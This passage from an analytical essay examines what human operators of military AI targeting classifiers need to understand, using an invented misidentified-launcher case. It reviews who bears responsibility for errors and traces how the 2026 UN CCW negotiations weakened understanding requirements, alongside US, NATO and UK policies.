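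The scale describes who does what, but not what they know. If software offers the analyst five vehicles and all five are lorries, choosing one is no safer than approving a single suggestion. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that they require training and explanations as well as a level on the scale. However, explanations may not help her much in the fail-safe role, because a wrong label often comes with a plausible explanation, and the video would probably help her more.

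### Where the verdicts on the launcher differ

None of these writers discusses the vehicle by the warehouse, but their answers can be applied to four versions of the case. In the first, the analyst has a blurred still, the score of 0.92 and ten seconds. In the second, she has no explanation of the label, but she knows that only six of 50 similar labels in the district proved right, and she has watched clear video of a crew raising a missile. In the third, a drone over the town attacks anything labelled "missile launcher" with a score above 0.9, and nobody reviews the labels. In the fourth, the same drone searches a desert with no civilians, where the classifier has made no mistakes in 3,000 varied and realistic trials.

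| What control requires | Still and score only | Good video, no explanation | No review, town | No review, desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding each output | No | Only if her own evidence counts | No | No |
| Understanding of limits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reliability | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control across the whole process | Only if others check the vehicle | Yes | No | Yes, if planners know the test results |
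| Tracking and tracing | Only if others check the vehicle | Yes, if someone accepts responsibility | No | Yes, if someone accepts responsibility |
| An operator as fail-safe | No | Not without an explanation | No | No |

The answers hardly differ when the labels are bad and nobody has other evidence. Even Davidovic's emphasis on results doesn't support using a drone that would be wrong about nine times in ten. An army could improve the analyst's current screen without first settling the philosophical dispute.

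With good video, an analyst can verify a target without needing the classifier's label. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirements, taken literally, would still reject that target because nobody can explain the label. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that rules for a weapon have to cover all its uses, including those without video. That would justify requiring an explanation where an operator has no independent evidence, but it is a weak reason to require one everywhere.

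The desert case divides them for another reason. The people who launch the drone know its limits well, so more understanding wouldn't settle the disagreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a machine would be deciding whom to kill, and better testing can't remove that objection. They also note that the launcher's crew might be wounded or trying to surrender, which would make it unlawful to attack them. The 3,000 trials of recognising launchers don't show that the drone would detect this.

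### Who answers for a mistake that nobody foresaw?

Suppose the vehicle was a drilling rig, the attack killed two workers, and nobody had thought of drilling rigs. A war-crimes conviction generally requires intent, knowledge or, on some accounts, recklessness. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect everyone from the programmers to the commander to point to their limited part in the decision and to the system's unpredictability. It may then be impossible to convict anyone.

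Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox of "known unknowns". It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure they could not specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail sometimes, which is itself a reason to anticipate harm. If 1% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a commander who orders 300 attacks has a 95% chance of attacking at least one wrong target and should expect about three, but can't predict which attacks will be the mistaken ones.

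A reasonable way to judge guilt is to ask what each person knew about the rate and kinds of error, what they could easily have found out, and what they did about it. Knowing in general that some errors will happen can't be enough for guilt, because artillery shells also go astray at a predictable rate, and every artillery commander would then be a criminal. But that knowledge must still count for something, or an army could excuse any error rate by saying that each particular error came as a surprise.

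In the invented case, that would spread responsibility unevenly. The developers would bear much of the blame if they knew that the training data lacked long civilian vehicles and didn't disclose it. If they did disclose it and the commander used the classifier over the town anyway, that blame would shift to the commander. Hughes cites the legal scholar Ford, who compares a commander who can't control an autonomous system to one who lets drunk subordinates fight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly describe a drunk driver who may be unable to react at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. An army that never checked the classifier's labels over the town likewise chose not to find out how many were wrong.

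The analyst is to blame if she had clear video and didn't open it. If she had only a blurred still and ten seconds, blaming her would punish the person who had the least chance of preventing the mistake. Spazian and colleagues warn that requiring users to understand and anticipate complex systems could burden them more than conventional weapons do. That burden would be fairer if the people who design the screen and set the pace of decisions shared it.

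Sometimes a mistaken attack will happen even though everyone acted reasonably. For example, a drilling rig with an unusual mast might fool both the classifier and the analyst, despite good tests and a careful look. Probably nobody is then guilty of a crime, although the state can still investigate and compensate the families. Boothby suggests that states may need to set minimum levels of trustworthiness for different military uses of AI. Officials would then have to decide in advance how many mistakes are acceptable, and could be asked to defend the figure. He also wants testers to have a complete list of every possible cause of failure, which is probably unattainable. But testers can at least add drilling rigs to the list after the first attack on one, which would make it hard for the army to claim that a second such attack was unforeseeable.

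## What have governments agreed that operators must understand?

No international agreement sets a minimum level of trustworthiness like the one Boothby suggests. Governments have come closest to shared rules on understanding in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states agreed on a text about autonomous weapons in September 2026. The text isn't binding, and it sets a lower standard of understanding than earlier drafts did. It covers only weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, so it probably doesn't apply to the analyst and her screen.

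### What the December 2025 draft asked for

The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on the text for three years and decided by consensus, so any state could block a sentence. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, recommended that before deploying an autonomous weapon, states ensure that its capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood". They should do this by testing the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and by training its operators and the people in the chain of command. They should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias as much as possible.

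Nearly all of this is about understanding limits. The draft does not require anyone to know why a classifier gave a particular vehicle its label.

The draft was firmer about effects, prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. If a commander has no idea how many lorries a drone will hit when it attacks anything it labels "missile launcher", launching it could break that rule, even if an engineer could explain each label afterwards.

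### Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable

By the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair's draft also called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. None of these words appears in the December draft. The delegations were far apart, according to an automatic transcript of the debate on the afternoon of 2 September, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control. Peru wanted the text to mention explainability and traceability, and Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with the law.

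Australia could accept the words with a qualifier such as "adequately". It argued that the words have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier. Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required.

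The United Kingdom paid more attention to who needs an explanation, and wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people making decisions about its development and use. This comes closest to requiring people to understand an output, although an engineer's briefing months before an attack might satisfy it. The UK also preferred to drop "traceable". It said that in technical use the word means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, which is closely related to explainability.

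Pakistan made the most careful case for keeping all four words. It argued that people can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon is predictable, so that they can anticipate what it will do, and reliable, so that it does this consistently. After the attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to hold anyone to account. Pakistan thus wanted explanations mainly for investigators, which is a more realistic use than helping an operator who has ten seconds per label, given how little heat maps have helped people judge single images.

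Earlier in the same session, Russia had said that it still did not understand exactly what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but said it would have trouble agreeing to undefined terms.

The words are ambiguous, whatever Russia's motives. In the invented case, only about 12% of checked launcher labels in the town were correct. If that share stays at 12% week after week, an army can predict the classifier's overall performance very well, but it can't predict which labels will be correct. "Explainable" is just as ambiguous. A supplier could add a heat map to every label and call the system explainable, even if the maps look the same for launchers and drilling rigs.

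Utrecht University, which took part as an observer, suggested a way around the dispute. It argued that other paragraphs of the draft already contained much of the substance. For example, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects covered predictability, and the rules on testing covered part of reliability. Only traceability was largely missing, so Utrecht proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

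This works well for predictability but less well for explainability. Utrecht found explainability in the requirement that people understand a weapon's expected use and effects, but that is closer to understanding the weapon's limits than to understanding an output.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had changed the requirement for understanding because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The draft would now require states to ensure only that a weapon "can be understood".

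The change in wording is small but could matter a great deal to an operator. Suppose testers write an excellent report on the classifier's errors over towns, but the operators never read it. The classifier's limits can be understood, since anyone who read the report would understand them, but the people using the classifier don't. Under the older wording, this would have been a failure, while under the new wording it arguably would not. The chair's reason for the change is fair, since no state can guarantee what an operator understands. But a state can test whether operators know when a classifier fails, as air forces test pilots on their aircraft, so the drafters could have asked for that.

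The same revision gave explainability less weight. That afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript, Chile regretted that the draft no longer treated explainability on a par with predictability, reliability and traceability. Peru, which had asked for explainability a day earlier, now praised the text for the other three. The weakening therefore began with the chair's search for a compromise, before the last night of talks.

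### The last night in Geneva

The largest cuts came on the final day. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, each with about ten legal experts. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that also cites the Post, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

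Human Rights Watch, again as reported by IANS, said the final text also dropped explainability and traceability, along with references to the design and development of autonomous weapons. The group blamed Russia and the United States for weakening provisions that other governments widely supported.

The Post based its account on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Neither government answered its questions. Austria's public complaint broadly supports the account. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria saying that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

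Both countries had given reasons earlier in the week. Besides complaining about unclear concepts, Russia holds that existing law fully covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States said on 2 September that some of the remaining paragraphs misstated IHL or went beyond the group's mandate. The next day it asked that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. "Explainable" is not a term of IHL, so this could be a sincere legal objection. But it is a better reason to label explainability a recommendation than to delete it.

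AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 countries reached agreement on Saturday. The official date is Friday 4 September, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". IANS reports that the text also still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Both statements are general enough for states that disagree on most other points to accept.

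Of the provisions that the group removed, the one on reviewing targets was probably the most valuable to someone in the analyst's position. It would have required a person to look at the target itself, while explainability concerns only the software's reasons. But it fits awkwardly into rules for weapons that attack without a person's intervention. Applied strictly, it would require a person to approve each target for many of these weapons, which may be why some states opposed it.

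For investigators, losing traceability is more serious. If a drone destroyed a drilling rig that it had labelled "missile launcher", they might have only the wreck to examine unless they had Utrecht's operational logs. With the logs, they might recover the image, the score and the version of the classifier, and then look for other vehicles it would mislabel.

States also qualified what they had agreed to. In the last open session, transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that, in its view, the report creates no new obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. A buyer doesn't necessarily need either: the analyst's army would have learned from a list of the vehicles in the training data that there were no long civilian lorries among them. But as far as has been reported, the text doesn't oblige a supplier to provide even that list.

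### "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not fully reflect the group's progress. The decision fell to the convention's Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal's wording changed. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, it had been reduced to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text read "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

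The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks the process gives either the United States or Russia a veto over binding rules. He is right about the veto, but both would also have had it under a negotiating mandate, because the convention requires consensus.

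The new mandate includes nothing about understanding, so supporters of an understanding requirement will have to argue for the deleted words again. They could improve their chances by defining those words. For example, "States should record how often each type of label proved right in the area of use" would be harder to dismiss as unclear than "reliable".

In August, the Red Cross had urged states to keep every element of the draft and recommended two additions for a future treaty (ICRC, 2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The second would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers, so they could not target a building that is military only because soldiers are using it.

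These limits would reduce what people have to understand, because a machine would no longer have to judge whether a person is a combatant or whether a community centre has become a barracks. But they would not make the machine's labels more accurate. A drone designed to attack only launchers would formally meet the second limit even if its classifier mistook lorries for launchers, so its users would still need to know how often that happens.

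### Rules that armed forces set for themselves

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. According to Tan, several of its provisions resemble those cut in Geneva, including one on using human judgement to check such weapons.

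American diplomats thus resisted international wording similar to rules that their own forces already had to follow. A government may prefer rules that it can change by itself. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, so it was unclear whether the requirements on human judgement and interfaces would remain.

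The principles for the responsible use of AI that NATO allies adopted in 2021 include "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent. The United States and Turkey, both NATO members, had therefore accepted these words in a political document five years before the Geneva text left them out.

British policy is more specific about people. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2022, says that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means for this. An analyst who approves labels is surely a relevant individual. But "appropriately" could require anything from a one-hour briefing to regular tests on the classifier's mistakes, and the principle gives no way to tell which is enough.

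### Systems that only advise

The adopted UN text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In the invented case, no weapon can fire until people have approved the label and ordered the attack, so the text appears not to apply. National and alliance rules differ on this point.

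| Rule | Force | Does it cover software that only advises? | Understanding it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN text (2026) | Not binding | Only if it is part of an autonomous weapon | Use and effects "can be understood" |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | Only if it is part of a weapon system | Interfaces that trained operators readily understand |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Yes | AI that is appropriately understandable |
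| UK policy (2022) | Ministry policy | Yes | Relevant people appropriately understand systems and outputs |

The American directive covers more than the UN text because its semi-autonomous category includes weapons that point out possible targets for an operator to choose from. A separate analysis tool such as Maven, which sends information to people rather than guiding a weapon, seems to fall outside it. The rules in the table with the broadest scope are also the least specific.

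The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias in the use of weapons that attack without a person's intervention. A commander can trust such a weapon too much when deciding whether to launch it, but most experiments on automation bias study people who receive advice and then decide. The draft did not cover systems that only give advice. An army could therefore avoid the rules by requiring an analyst to approve each attack, even if the analyst had only ten seconds to do so.

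The chair's interpretation narrows this loophole. Before the text was adopted, he stated that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. Patriot can fire by itself in automatic mode, so on this reading it would count as autonomous even when its crew approves every shot. A system with an approval button would be exempt only if it could not attack without that approval.

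The boundary of an autonomous weapon system can also move. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes that the final wording requires only that components operate "together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second program may check it and any of several weapons may attack it. Sari concludes that people may not be able to say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the text could cover a component merely because it can feed information to such a weapon.

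If the analyst's army connected her classifier to a drone that attacks by itself, the classifier might therefore become part of an autonomous weapon, even though her screen would look the same. It might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari doubts that states clearly intended such a broad result. The chair had said the new wording meant the same as the old.

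Governments discuss advisory systems mostly in other forums, with even less binding results. Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes an informal UN exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June on AI in military targeting and decision-making. The United States did not attend. The international REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced voluntary declarations. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 declaration, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor.

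The legal duty to verify targets still applies when an analyst uses an advisory system. But that duty does not specify what she must know about the software, how to test her knowledge, or how much time she must have to look at the vehicle. For now, her own armed forces decide all of this.
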